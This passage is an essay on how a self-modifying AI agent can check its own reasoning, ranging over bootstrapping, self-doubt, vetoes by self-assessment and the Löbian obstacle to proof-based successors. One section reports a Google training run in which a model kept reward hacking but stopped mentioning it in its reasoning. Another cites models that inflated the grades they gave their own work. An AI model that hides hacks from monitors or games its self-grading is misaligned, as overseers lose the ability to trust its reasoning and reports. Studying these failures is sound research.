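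Alston argues that a regress follows if someone who sees a tree must justify her reliance on perception before her belief in the tree is justified. If she needs both the sight of the tree and a justified belief that seeing is reliable, her belief in the tree has a new, richer basis. By the same reasoning, she now needs a justified belief that the richer basis is reliable, and so on. At some point a basis has to be good enough without a further guarantee, and Alston asks why that shouldn't be the original one.

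Alston concedes that his argument can't convince somebody who doubts perception, because that person would reject the sample. It can only help people who rely on perception in practice and wonder whether they have any reason to. He also accepts that nobody can achieve "full reflective justification", in which a person argues for every premise, then for the premises of those arguments too. To defend one entry in the sample, the woman would have to cite a principle about when perceptual beliefs are justified. To defend the principle, she would have to cite the reliability of perception, which is what she set out to show. (Löb's theorem, discussed below, puts a comparable limit on formal systems.) Alston thinks this matters little, because a belief can be justified even if nobody can complete such a defence.

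Alston later conceded, in a 1993 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the same defence works for crystal-ball gazing. If gazing is reliable, its track record can show that it is. He calls this offering "a stone instead of bread", because people who ask about a source want to know whether it is one of the reliable ones. An agent audits itself for the same reason, to find out whether its own reasoning is reliable.

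### The gauge that confirms itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge is accurate, although she doesn't know whether it is. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that it reads "full" and, because she trusts it, that the tank is full. She concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, without ever checking the tank another way, she notes that the gauge has never been wrong and infers that it is reliable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*.

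Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyes, gauge and reasoning are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified. Vogel takes this to show that the theory is wrong. The problem arises even if she doesn't generalise from many cases. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then establish its reliability with one glance.

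Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. If a theory instead requires them to know this first, they have to learn it from some source that they already know is reliable. Because people have a limited number of sources, they would soon be arguing in a circle. James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to scepticism.

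Philosophers who accept some circular support admit that it won't persuade a doubter, and some of them, including Peter Markie in *Easy knowledge* (2005), think this is its only flaw. Crispin Wright holds that people can't justify their trust in perception this way, but that they are entitled to it without evidence, since otherwise they couldn't inquire into anything. That is a good practical reason to trust a faculty, but it isn't evidence that the faculty works. The dispute is still open. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why people shouldn't be able to use a legitimate method to certify itself.

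The disagreement matters less once an agent has a specific reason for doubt. Michael Bergmann considers somebody who has come to doubt her colour vision. She can't restore her confidence by looking at colours, because she would be relying on the vision she doubts. An agent that has just rewritten its updater, and knows that such rewrites sometimes go wrong, is closer to her position than to that of Roxanne, who merely didn't know whether her gauge was reliable.

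Titelbaum's diagnosis of the gauge case is more useful here because it gives a way to tell good checks from bad ones. On his view, an investigation that could not have undermined a claim can't support it. He imagines a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests to the court, truthfully if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The king will hear convincing stories whether or not the rumour is true, so they give him no reason to believe it, even if every story is true.

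Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation*, which he defines as one where the investigator begins without justification for the claim. She knows in advance that she won't end up with justification for denying it, and that she will end up with justification for believing it if it is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification would rule out such investigations, except in a few special cases such as those involving memory loss.

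The purchasing agent's reviews are different because they sometimes go against its earlier choice. Suppose the agent has chosen A, B is actually better, and the agent reviews its choice by starting from even odds and weighing ten new reports. Misleading reports would cause a sound agent to conclude that A was better about 8% of the time. The faulty agent would reach that conclusion about 44% of the time, because it needs only four reports for A to outweigh six for B. It would still find its mistake more than half the time.

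So the third premise is too strong. A check that relies on a damaged source can still be informative if it is more likely to fail when something is wrong than when nothing is.

### Trusting a mind that will change

An agent considering a modification also has to decide how far to trust beliefs that it doesn't hold yet. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this, called *Reflection*, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes as follows:

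$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r$$

Here $Cr_0$ is a person's present confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and $Cr_1$ is her confidence at some later time. She should, in effect, treat her later self as an expert. Supposing she will be 70% sure of rain tomorrow evening, she should be 70% sure of it now. If she doesn't know what she will think, her confidence now should be the average of the levels she might reach, weighted by how likely she considers each.

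David Christensen's counterexample to Reflection is a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take LSQ also knows that she will later be 99% sure she can fly. Reflection therefore requires her to be 99% sure now, even though taking the drug isn't evidence that she can fly.

Van Fraassen originally defended the rule by arguing that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who broke it. This is true even in the LSQ case. If the woman now thinks there's a 0.1% chance that she can fly, she would sell the bookmaker a ticket for a tenth of a cent that pays a dollar if she can. Once she has taken the drug, she would buy it back for 99 cents. Briggs argues that this shows only *self-doubt*, not incoherence. The woman suspects that her own beliefs are incoherent, and she may have good evidence for the suspicion.

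In his reply to critics, van Fraassen (1995) observed that their examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. Similarly, a self-modifying agent may often foresee that its next rewrite will disorder its reasoning.

Briggs's repair subtracts the distortion that a person expects:

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r - D_r$$

$$D_r = \sum_{W} \left[\,r - Cr_0(A \mid W)\,\right] Cr_0(W \mid Cr_1(A) = r)$$

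Each $W$ is a way she could arrive at confidence $r$, described by the evidence she would have received. The bracket measures how far $r$ exceeds the confidence she now thinks that evidence warrants, and the sum averages this excess over all the ways. If she is sure that she will update correctly on true evidence, $D_r$ is zero and the rule reduces to Reflection. In the LSQ case, $D_r$ is 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989, so her confidence stays at 0.1%.

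The correction can also be small. In an example that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, a woman is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. She is sure that he'll convince her completely of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed right and a 5% chance that he guessed wrong. So if she supposes that she will become certain of heads, she should now be 95% sure that the coin landed heads.

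Suppose the purchasing agent is sound now but is about to install an update that may introduce the double-counting fault. It has just chosen A, it starts from even odds, and ten reports will follow. What should it believe now, supposing it will end up 80% sure of A?

A sound updater reaches 80% when six reports favour A, and 80% is then the right answer. A faulty one reaches 80% when only four do, and the right answer is then 20%, so its confidence is 60 points too high. From even odds, the agent is as likely to receive four reports for A as six. The recommended confidence therefore depends only on how likely the update is to introduce the fault:

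| Chance that the update introduces the fault | Expected distortion | Recommended confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 80% |
| 10% | 6 points | 74% |
| 50% | 30 points | 50% |
| 100% | 60 points | 20% |

The repair therefore needs an estimate of the agent's reliability, which the agent has to get from somewhere else. Briggs's definition also assumes that the agent knows what it should conclude from each possible set of reports. If the agent is already corrupt, it will use its corrupt beliefs both to estimate its reliability and to decide what it should conclude.

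Vague self-doubt doesn't help much either. If an agent thinks it is as likely to overrate A as to underrate it, the expected errors cancel and $D_r$ is close to zero. The agent should then defer to its later self even if it expects that self to reason badly. Briggs calls this "something of a lucky evidential coincidence", since the agent defers only because it has no useful information about how it will go wrong.

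### What a pass is worth

The agent might try to estimate its reliability by testing itself. In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's updater is corrupt, and that a checker passes 95% of sound updaters and 20% of corrupt ones. If the updater passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is corrupt:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.020}{0.875} \approx 2.3\%$$

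That would be a useful test. But now suppose that 80% of corruptions also disable the checker, so that it always passes. The other 20% leave it working, and it passes a fifth of those. Altogether 84% of corrupt updaters pass, since 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84, and the sum becomes:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.84}{0.10 \times 0.84 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.084}{0.939} \approx 8.9\%$$

The pass has brought the chance of corruption down from 10% to about 9%. Other shares of disabling corruptions give these results:

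| Corruptions that disable the checker | Chance of corruption after a pass | Chance of corruption after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 26% |
| All | 10.5% | 0% |

In the bottom row, a pass is slight evidence that the updater is corrupt, because every corrupt updater passes while a sound one occasionally fails by mistake. An agent that fails can therefore be sure its updater is sound.

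Repeating the test doesn't help against shared faults. The figures here assume that a working checker's errors are independent from one test to the next. If no corruption disables the checker, five passes in a row reduce the chance of corruption to about 0.005%. If 80% of corruptions disable it, five passes leave the chance at 10.3%, because a disabled checker passes the updater every time, while a working one sometimes fails a sound updater. The agent can't learn the 80% figure from its own records either, because a corrupt updater with a disabled checker produces an unbroken series of passes, which looks like strong evidence that the updater is sound.

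The agent also uses the suspect updater for this calculation. Suppose the purchasing agent last decided to keep its present updater, so it counts a pass, which supports that decision, twice. Even if no corruption disables the checker, a pass should raise the odds that the updater is sound only from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1. With double counting, the odds rise to about 203 to 1, and the agent puts the chance of corruption at 0.5% instead of 2.3%. A different fault might distort the agent's initial 10% estimate of that chance, or keep it from considering that the checker could be broken.

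### Why faults are easier to find than to rule out

A failed check can be much stronger evidence than a passed one. If a checker never fails a sound updater, one failure proves corruption, even if the checker misses most corrupt updaters. A pass proves soundness only if the checker catches every corrupt updater. If 84% of corrupt updaters pass, a pass multiplies the odds of soundness by at most 1/0.84, or about 1.2. With a 10% prior chance of corruption, a pass would still leave an 8.5% chance, even if the checker passed every sound updater.

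A contradiction is the closest thing to conclusive evidence that something has gone wrong. If an agent's updating leads it to believe both that A is the better supplier and that A isn't, there is a fault in the evidence or in the updating. The agent can conclude this without trusting its updater, because assuming that everything is in order leads to the contradiction. Consistency is not comparably strong evidence that the updating is sound, since an updater with a steady bias may also be consistent. A failed prediction is weaker evidence of a fault than a contradiction, because sound agents also make wrong predictions, but a long series of failures can be nearly as strong.

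A damaged agent can find a fault in these ways, but only if it notices the contradiction and takes it seriously. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) uses "bootstrapping" for the habit of dismissing warnings about one's reasoning (an example of what philosophers call higher-order evidence) by appealing to the conclusions those warnings call into question. An agent with that habit could explain away any failure.

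Some faults produce few contradictions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman suggested that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would give people so many inconsistent beliefs that they would stop trusting it. Consistent beliefs are therefore some evidence against random faults. But if vision were systematically unreliable, its errors might be consistent with one another, and people would keep trusting it.

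The purchasing agent's fault is systematic. After four reports for A and six for B, it is 80% sure of A and 20% sure of B. These add up to 100%, so testing whether its beliefs are consistent at that moment doesn't reveal the fault. The fault appears only when the agent compares beliefs across cases. If it still accepts that each report is right two times in three, it could have written down beforehand that four reports out of ten for A would leave A at 20%, then noticed that it ended up at 80%. The replay test also exposes it.

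A slightly different fault would survive both tests. Suppose the agent has a fixed belief that inspectors lean against whichever supplier it used last. After choosing A, it expects four-sevenths of reports to favour A if A is better, and one-seventh if B is better. A report for A is then four times as likely if A is better, and a report for B is twice as likely if B is better, which are the same weights that double counting produces.

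The agent now follows Bayes' rule perfectly, so its later beliefs match what it wrote down beforehand. The replay test still gives two different answers, but the agent can explain why. It thinks its last choice *should* matter, because inspectors hold that choice against the supplier.

Comparing this agent's predictions with the reports would reveal its corruption, though. If B is better, about 33 of every 100 reports will favour A. The agent's theory predicts about 57 if A is better and 14 if B is, and 33 is about five standard deviations from either figure. The agent only has to count the reports, without weighing them, to discover this mismatch.

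Suppose the agent weighs reports correctly, but its memory stores a random half of the reports favouring B as reports favouring A. If B is better, about 67 of every 100 reports favour B, and the agent misfiles about 33 of them. Its log then shows about 67 reports for A and 33 for B, the same split that honest inspectors would produce if A were better. The agent becomes almost certain of A. Its beliefs are coherent, a replay gives the same answer whichever supplier it chose last, and it correctly predicts what the log will contain. To find the fault, it would have to compare its beliefs with something outside the log, such as how many gloves tear in use, and store that number correctly.

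## What to do when a belief and the agent's check on it disagree

An agent whose check works still has to decide how much authority to give it. Agolli imagines an AI agent looking for security flaws in a widely used software library. The agent traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and correctly reasons that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record can't point to an error, but warns that investigations like this one usually turn out to be defective. This time the warning is misleading, but the agent can't know that.

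The source code is *first-order evidence*, because it bears directly on whether an attacker could exploit the function. The warning is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about whether the agent reasoned well. It bears on the function only indirectly, by giving the agent a reason to doubt its conclusion.

In Agolli's case, the agent accepts the warning in its *self-assessment*, its own judgment about whether its belief is justified, but still believes that the function is unsafe. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, after a Greek word for weakness of will. It means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify the belief.

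A designer could prevent akrasia by making the agent drop every conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the conclusion or the self-assessment is more likely to be wrong, even though a check seems pointless if the agent can ignore it.

### Which should give way?

On one view, the agent should give up the belief. In *Epistemic Akrasia*, Christensen describes Anya, a medical resident who has calculated a patient's drug dose. She then learns that she has been awake for 30 hours, and she knows she often miscalculates doses when tired. Christensen thinks she should lose confidence in her answer even if it is right, because the kind of mistake she may have made tends to produce wrong doses.

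According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Sophie Horowitz argues that permitting akrasia in cases like this would also permit bootstrapping. The security agent could assume after every warning that its belief was still right, and then conclude that the warnings were worthless, much as Roxanne concluded that her fuel gauge was reliable.

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum holds that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. He agrees that akrasia is irrational, but for the security agent this implies giving up the self-assessment rather than the belief about the function. If the code made it rational to believe that the function was unsafe, and the warning made it rational to believe that this belief was irrational, the agent could be both akratic and fully rational, which Titelbaum thinks is impossible. He concludes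 in *In Defense of Right Reason* (2012) that a person's total evidence can never be misleading about what is rational. On this view, the agent is therefore mistaken to accept that its belief is unjustified.

Claire Field's *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) argues against Titelbaum's thesis, starting from the ordinary idea that a belief on any subject can be rational but false. Christensen objects that even if people can discover the rules of reasoning without experience, the process they use can malfunction, and whether it is malfunctioning is an empirical question. This objection is especially relevant to an agent that rewrites itself, because a recent rewrite of its reasoning is evidence about whether that process is working.

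Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson think the agent doesn't have to give up either belief. The code supports the belief about the function, the warning supports the belief about the agent's reasoning, and an agent that follows all its evidence will hold both.

Lasonen-Aarnio also argues that the alternative leads to a regress. Suppose the rule is to believe what the evidence supports unless there is reason to think one has misjudged it. An agent might have reason to think it has misapplied that rule too, so the rule needs another exception, and so on. The regress ends only if some rule holds regardless of any warning. But if such rules are possible, the original rule of following the evidence could be one of them. Defenders of this view still have to explain why Anya would seem so unreasonable if she gave the drug without checking the dose.

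Christensen doesn't think akrasia is always irrational. He imagines Chitra, a student whose professors have convinced her that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational, although beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate. She is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as earlier ones did, but thinks this confidence is irrational. Christensen considers this the most rational response to her evidence. Her doubt gives her no reason to expect a poisonous sandwich, whereas Anya's doubt gives her a reason to expect a wrong dose. On his account, an agent should lower its confidence in a belief when a warning suggests that the belief is likely to be false.

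### The case for always deferring

The security agent can't follow Titelbaum and reject the warning as misleading, because it doesn't know that the warning is misleading. The best defence of the veto starts from this ignorance. Suppose nine warnings in ten are accurate and the agent can't tell which. Dropping its conclusion after every warning will then be right nine times as often as keeping it after every warning.

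Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar argument, though she thinks keeping the belief can be rational. Someone who keeps a belief despite a credible warning shows a bad disposition, because the same disposition would usually preserve mistakes. It would be better to give up beliefs only when the warning is accurate, but she thinks people can't normally do this. She compares them to climbers who double-check their equipment. A climber who double-checked only after making a mistake would have to be sensitive to a mistake she had failed to notice.

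Miriam Schoenfield's distinction between the best plan to make and the best plan to follow also supports deferring to the check. A person who has to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late may do best by planning to leave at 10. Similarly, an agent that knows it reasons imperfectly may do best by planning always to defer, even though a perfect reasoner would do better by following the evidence in each case.

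Agolli accepts that this defence works for an agent that can't tell good warnings from bad ones. But whether a particular agent can tell them apart is an empirical question. The agent only has to do so well enough to get better results than it would by always deferring.

### An agent with a useful signal

Agolli describes an agent whose decisions to keep or drop a challenged conclusion depend on an internal signal, such as a state of confidence, that is related to whether its reasoning was sound. But the agent's self-assessment can't use that signal and has no record of how well its decisions to keep conclusions have tracked good reasoning. He calls such an agent *dissociated*.

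In Agolli's example, the agent receives warnings that its reasoning for 1,000 conclusions was defective. The warnings are accurate for 900 conclusions, which he calls ill-founded. They are misleading for the other 100, which he calls well-founded, where the reasoning was sound. The agent gains one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses one for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores nothing for dropping either.

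The signal is present in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. The agent has three sensible policies:

| Policy | Well-founded kept | Ill-founded kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion only if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |

Without the signal, deferring is much better than keeping everything. With it, deferring costs the agent 50 points. Following the signal beats deferring whenever

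$$\frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{well-founded})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{ill-founded})} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,w}{\pi\,v}$$

where π is the share of warned conclusions that are well-founded, *v* is the gain from keeping one of these, and *w* is the loss from keeping an ill-founded one. In the example, the left side is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and the right side is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

The result depends on the penalty for keeping an ill-founded conclusion. If the penalty were three points, the right side would rise to 27. Following the signal would then score 95 − 135 = −40, so deferring would be better. An agent whose mistakes are more serious therefore needs a much better signal before it should resist a warning.

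Agolli says nobody has shown that any current AI system is dissociated in his sense. Researchers have found internal states in language models that predict whether an answer is correct, sometimes better than the model's own verdict does. But his argument needs a signal of sound reasoning, which is different from correctness because bad reasoning can reach a correct answer and misleading data can lead good reasoning to a wrong one. That signal must also guide which beliefs the agent keeps after a credible warning, while remaining unavailable to the agent's self-assessment. No study has tested this combination.

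### Why disagreement exposes the check's mistakes

So far the self-assessment has only passed on the evaluator's warnings. Agolli next gives it some information of its own, from a quick but fallible test of the disputed reasoning. The self-assessment approves a conclusion that passes the test and rejects one that fails. The agent still decides what to keep by the signal alone. The 1,000 cases divide as follows:

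| Signal | Test | Well-founded | Ill-founded | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 | Keep | Approve |
| Present | Failed | 57 | 44 | Keep | Reject |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 | Drop | Approve |
| Absent | Failed | 3 | 836 | Drop | Reject |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. It correctly approves 40 and rejects 880. A designer who saw this record would probably trust it to veto conclusions.

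But a veto matters only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. That happens in 101 cases, and the conclusion is well-founded in 57 of them, so the self-assessment is wrong more often than right. With the veto, the agent keeps only the 39 conclusions in the top row, and its score falls from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37.

The veto performs badly because nearly all of the self-assessment's mistakes occur when it disagrees with the agent. Most of the warned conclusions are easy for both processes, which agree in 878 cases and are both wrong in only 4 of them. In the other 122 cases they disagree, so exactly one must be wrong. The self-assessment makes 80 mistakes overall and the agent makes 50. Excluding the 4 they share, the self-assessment is wrong in 76 of the disagreements and the agent in 46.

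To decide whether a veto would help, a designer needs to know how often the self-assessment is right about conclusions the agent would otherwise keep. The figure of 920 doesn't measure this, because most of those successes are obvious rejections that the agent would have made anyway. Shared faults are a separate problem, because they may produce no conflict at all.

### Training until they agree

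The conflict itself doesn't indicate what to repair. Agolli gives the example of an agent that concludes that a company has paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. From the outside, this looks like the security agent's conflict, but here the belief is at fault.

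Agolli also constructs two populations of 1,000 warned conclusions. In both, 100 conclusions are well-founded, the agent keeps 140, and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000. The populations differ only in how many of the 140 are well-founded. The table shows what happens if the agent adopts a veto, or if its self-assessment copies the agent's decisions, a rule he calls the *echo*.

| | 95 of the 140 are well-founded | 45 of the 140 are well-founded |
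|---|---|---|
| Score before any change | +50 | −50 |
| Score with a veto | 0 | 0 |
| Correct self-assessments before any change | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments with the echo | 950 | 850 |

The veto hurts the left agent and helps the right one, while the echo makes the left agent's self-assessment more accurate and the right agent's less accurate. A rule based only on the conflicts has to treat both agents alike, because their conflicts are identical.

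Training that rewards agreement has the same weakness. An agent can earn the reward by dropping whatever its self-assessment rejects, or by approving whatever it already believes. The training could therefore improve measured agreement while damaging good beliefs or a good check.

No study has trained a model specifically to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree, but Agolli cites experiments in which each kind of damage occurred. Huang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to review their own answers without outside feedback, and the models changed correct answers to incorrect ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting (2025) rewarded models in training according to the grades they gave their own work, and the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

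Agreement between an agent's beliefs and its checks on them can also fall when the agent improves. If the invoice agent's check had at first approved its mistaken conclusion, there would have been no conflict. A better check would create one, at least until the agent learned to act on the result. This is particularly dangerous for an agent that chooses its own rewrites, because if it accepts those that reduce conflict, it may reject a better checker and install one that merely repeats its conclusions.

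Google accidentally produced a related failure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for *reward hacks* (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who read only the reasoning might have thought that the penalty was working.

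In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, although the comparison involves only two runs. Google also did not train the model to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree, but the cases are similar in that training removed a visible sign of trouble without removing the trouble. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

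### Scrutiny without a veto

Agolli proposes a principle he calls *Comparative Authority*, under which a negative self-assessment should prompt the agent to examine a conclusion but not automatically drop it. The self-assessment should veto the conclusion only if there is evidence that the veto would help the agent tell sound reasoning from defective among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

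His example shows why the agent shouldn't ignore the self-assessment either. Of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are ill-founded, compared with only 1 of the 39 approved ones. Suppose the agent now has to decide which of them to report to other investigators. A well-founded report earns a point and an ill-founded one loses a point. For 0.2 points, the agent can verify a conclusion conclusively before reporting it, and withhold it if it is ill-founded. The possible policies score as follows:

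| What the agent does with the 140 conclusions | Score |
|---|---|
| Reports only the 39 approved ones | 37 |
| Reports all of them unchecked | 50 |
| Verifies all of them first | 67 |
| Reports the approved ones and verifies the rejected ones | 73.8 |

The best policy is for the agent to use its self-assessment to decide which conclusions to examine more closely. It keeps believing the disputed conclusions while it examines them, because they are still slightly more likely to be well-founded than not. A self-assessment that only repeated the agent's beliefs would not provide the information needed to choose what to examine.

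A longer-term repair would give the self-assessment the information it lacks, which could be the internal signal itself or a record of how often the agent had been right to keep a conclusion after a warning. Agolli argues that using such a record isn't bootstrapping if somebody compiled it by comparing the agent's decisions with the facts. The self-assessment should also keep its own tests, so that it can still disagree.

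An agent that may be corrupt needs the comparison with the facts. Without it, the purchasing agent might take its inflated confidence as a sign of sound reasoning and overrule its self-assessment exactly where its updater was faulty.

Agolli suggests testing whether real systems have a useful signal by giving them investigations whose soundness the experimenters already know. Some should reach true conclusions by bad reasoning, and others should reach false conclusions by good reasoning from misleading inputs. The experimenters would then issue both accurate and misleading warnings. They would measure whether, among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejected, the signal distinguished sound from defective reasoning. They could also strengthen or suppress the signal, which in a dissociated agent should change which conclusions it keeps without changing its self-assessments.

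Agolli also separates what an agent should believe from what it should do. A warning too weak to overturn a belief can still be a good reason to postpone an action that would be hard to reverse. The chess agent could go on believing its patch was harmless and still wait for an independent test before installing it, because after installation its successor would judge whether the patch had been a mistake.

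## Proving that a successor can be trusted

The chess agent could go beyond an independent test and refuse to install any patch until it had a mathematical proof that the patch was an improvement. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, not just the ones somebody tested, so it looks like the best hope of certifying a successor in advance.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that works this way. It runs two programs side by side. One deals with the machine's task, such as playing chess. The other searches for pairs that consist of a rewrite and a proof about that rewrite. The proofs start from axioms describing the machine's hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. As soon as the searcher finds a proof of the *target theorem*, the machine carries out the rewrite,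 which may replace any of its software, including the searcher. The target theorem is an inequality:

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

The right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes must beat waiting for any of them. The design lets the machine change even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one, just as Gandhi judges the pill by his current values when he refuses it.

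Schmidhuber was often asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. His answer is that the first proof already covers them. A rewrite that would lead to a disaster later isn't useful, so no correct proof will show that it is. This is a demanding requirement, because the first proof has to cover the consequences of proofs that nobody has found yet.

One of Schmidhuber's easy cases is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. It takes almost no time to install and should save far more. But a faster searcher gets through more proofs in the same time, so it may carry out rewrites that the present machine would never have reached. To prove that the speed-up helps, the machine has to show that none of these rewrites would be disastrous, and it can't examine them one by one. The natural argument is that the faster searcher will act only on proofs, and that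 whatever it proves is true.

The machine can establish the first half of that argument by reading the code, but the second half is a claim about its own proof system. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. A mathematician studying the machine can reasonably assume this, but the machine itself would have to prove it.

### What a formal system can prove about itself

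A *formal system* is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further sentences. A *proof* is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it. Logicians say that a system "proves" a sentence if such a list exists, even if nobody has written it down. The examples below use Peano arithmetic (PA), which deals with the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of ordinary mathematics.

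A system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems are unsound. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a system that is consistent but unsound.

Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so a system that handles arithmetic can also express claims about its own proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel used this to prove his second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms.

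Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if a system *T* proves □φ → φ, where □φ is the sentence "*T* proves φ", then *T* proves φ.

The *soundness schema* for *T* is the collection of all sentences of the form □φ → φ, meaning "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a consistent *T* can prove such a sentence only when it also proves φ. For example, let φ be "the patch is harmless". If *T* could prove "if *T* proves that the patch is harmless, then it is harmless" without any information about the patch, it would also prove that the patch is harmless, whatever the patch did.

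The proof uses three facts about provability:

- *Necessitation*: if *T* proves A, then *T* also proves □A, because *T* can verify the steps of a proof.
- *Distribution*: *T* proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- *Positive introspection*: *T* proves □A → □□A, which is necessitation carried out inside *T*.

It also needs a sentence ψ that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies one. Now assume that *T* proves □φ → φ. Then *T* proves each of these lines:

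| Line | *T* proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | The construction of ψ |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 1, necessitation and distribution |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 2 and distribution |
| 4 | □ψ → □□ψ | Positive introspection |
| 5 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 7 | □ψ → φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ψ | Lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □ψ | Line 8 and necessitation |
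| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

Lines 2 to 5 show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. Line 6 allows the step from "*T* proves φ" to φ. This gives line 7, which is the condition that ψ expresses, so *T* proves ψ, and φ follows.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, the sentence "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that *T* is consistent. If *T* proved that sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

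Designers can't solve this problem by adding the soundness schema to *T* as extra axioms. They can write down a system whose axioms assert its own soundness, but Löb's theorem applies to that system too, so the system proves every statement, including that every patch is harmless.

### From one agent to the next

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) worked out what this means for self-modification. An agent *tiles* if it has certain features and does not want to change them in its later versions, so the same pattern repeats in each one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can tile.

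Call the parent A1 and the successor A0, and suppose that both have the goal G. A1 reasons in a system T1 and takes an action only if T1 proves that the action leads to G. A0 follows the same rule with a system T0. Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs a proof in T1 that building A0 leads to G. The obvious argument goes as follows:

1. A0 will take an action *b* only if T0 proves that *b* leads to G.
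2. If T0 proves that *b* leads to G, then *b* does lead to G.
3. Therefore whatever A0 does will lead to G.

A1 can establish the first step from A0's code. The second step is the soundness schema for T0, applied to sentences about actions and the goal. If T0 and T1 are the same system, A1 has to prove its own system sound for those sentences. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T1 proves, for every action *b*, that *b* leads to G. But then even the worst action would pass A1's test. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness schema, so a proof-based agent can't fully trust a successor that reasons as it does.

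A1 could skip the second step if it knew exactly what A0 would do, because it could then prove that this action leads to G. But an agent that can predict its successor's every action is already as clever as the successor. *New report*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the *Vingean principle*. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly, without predicting its exact actions.

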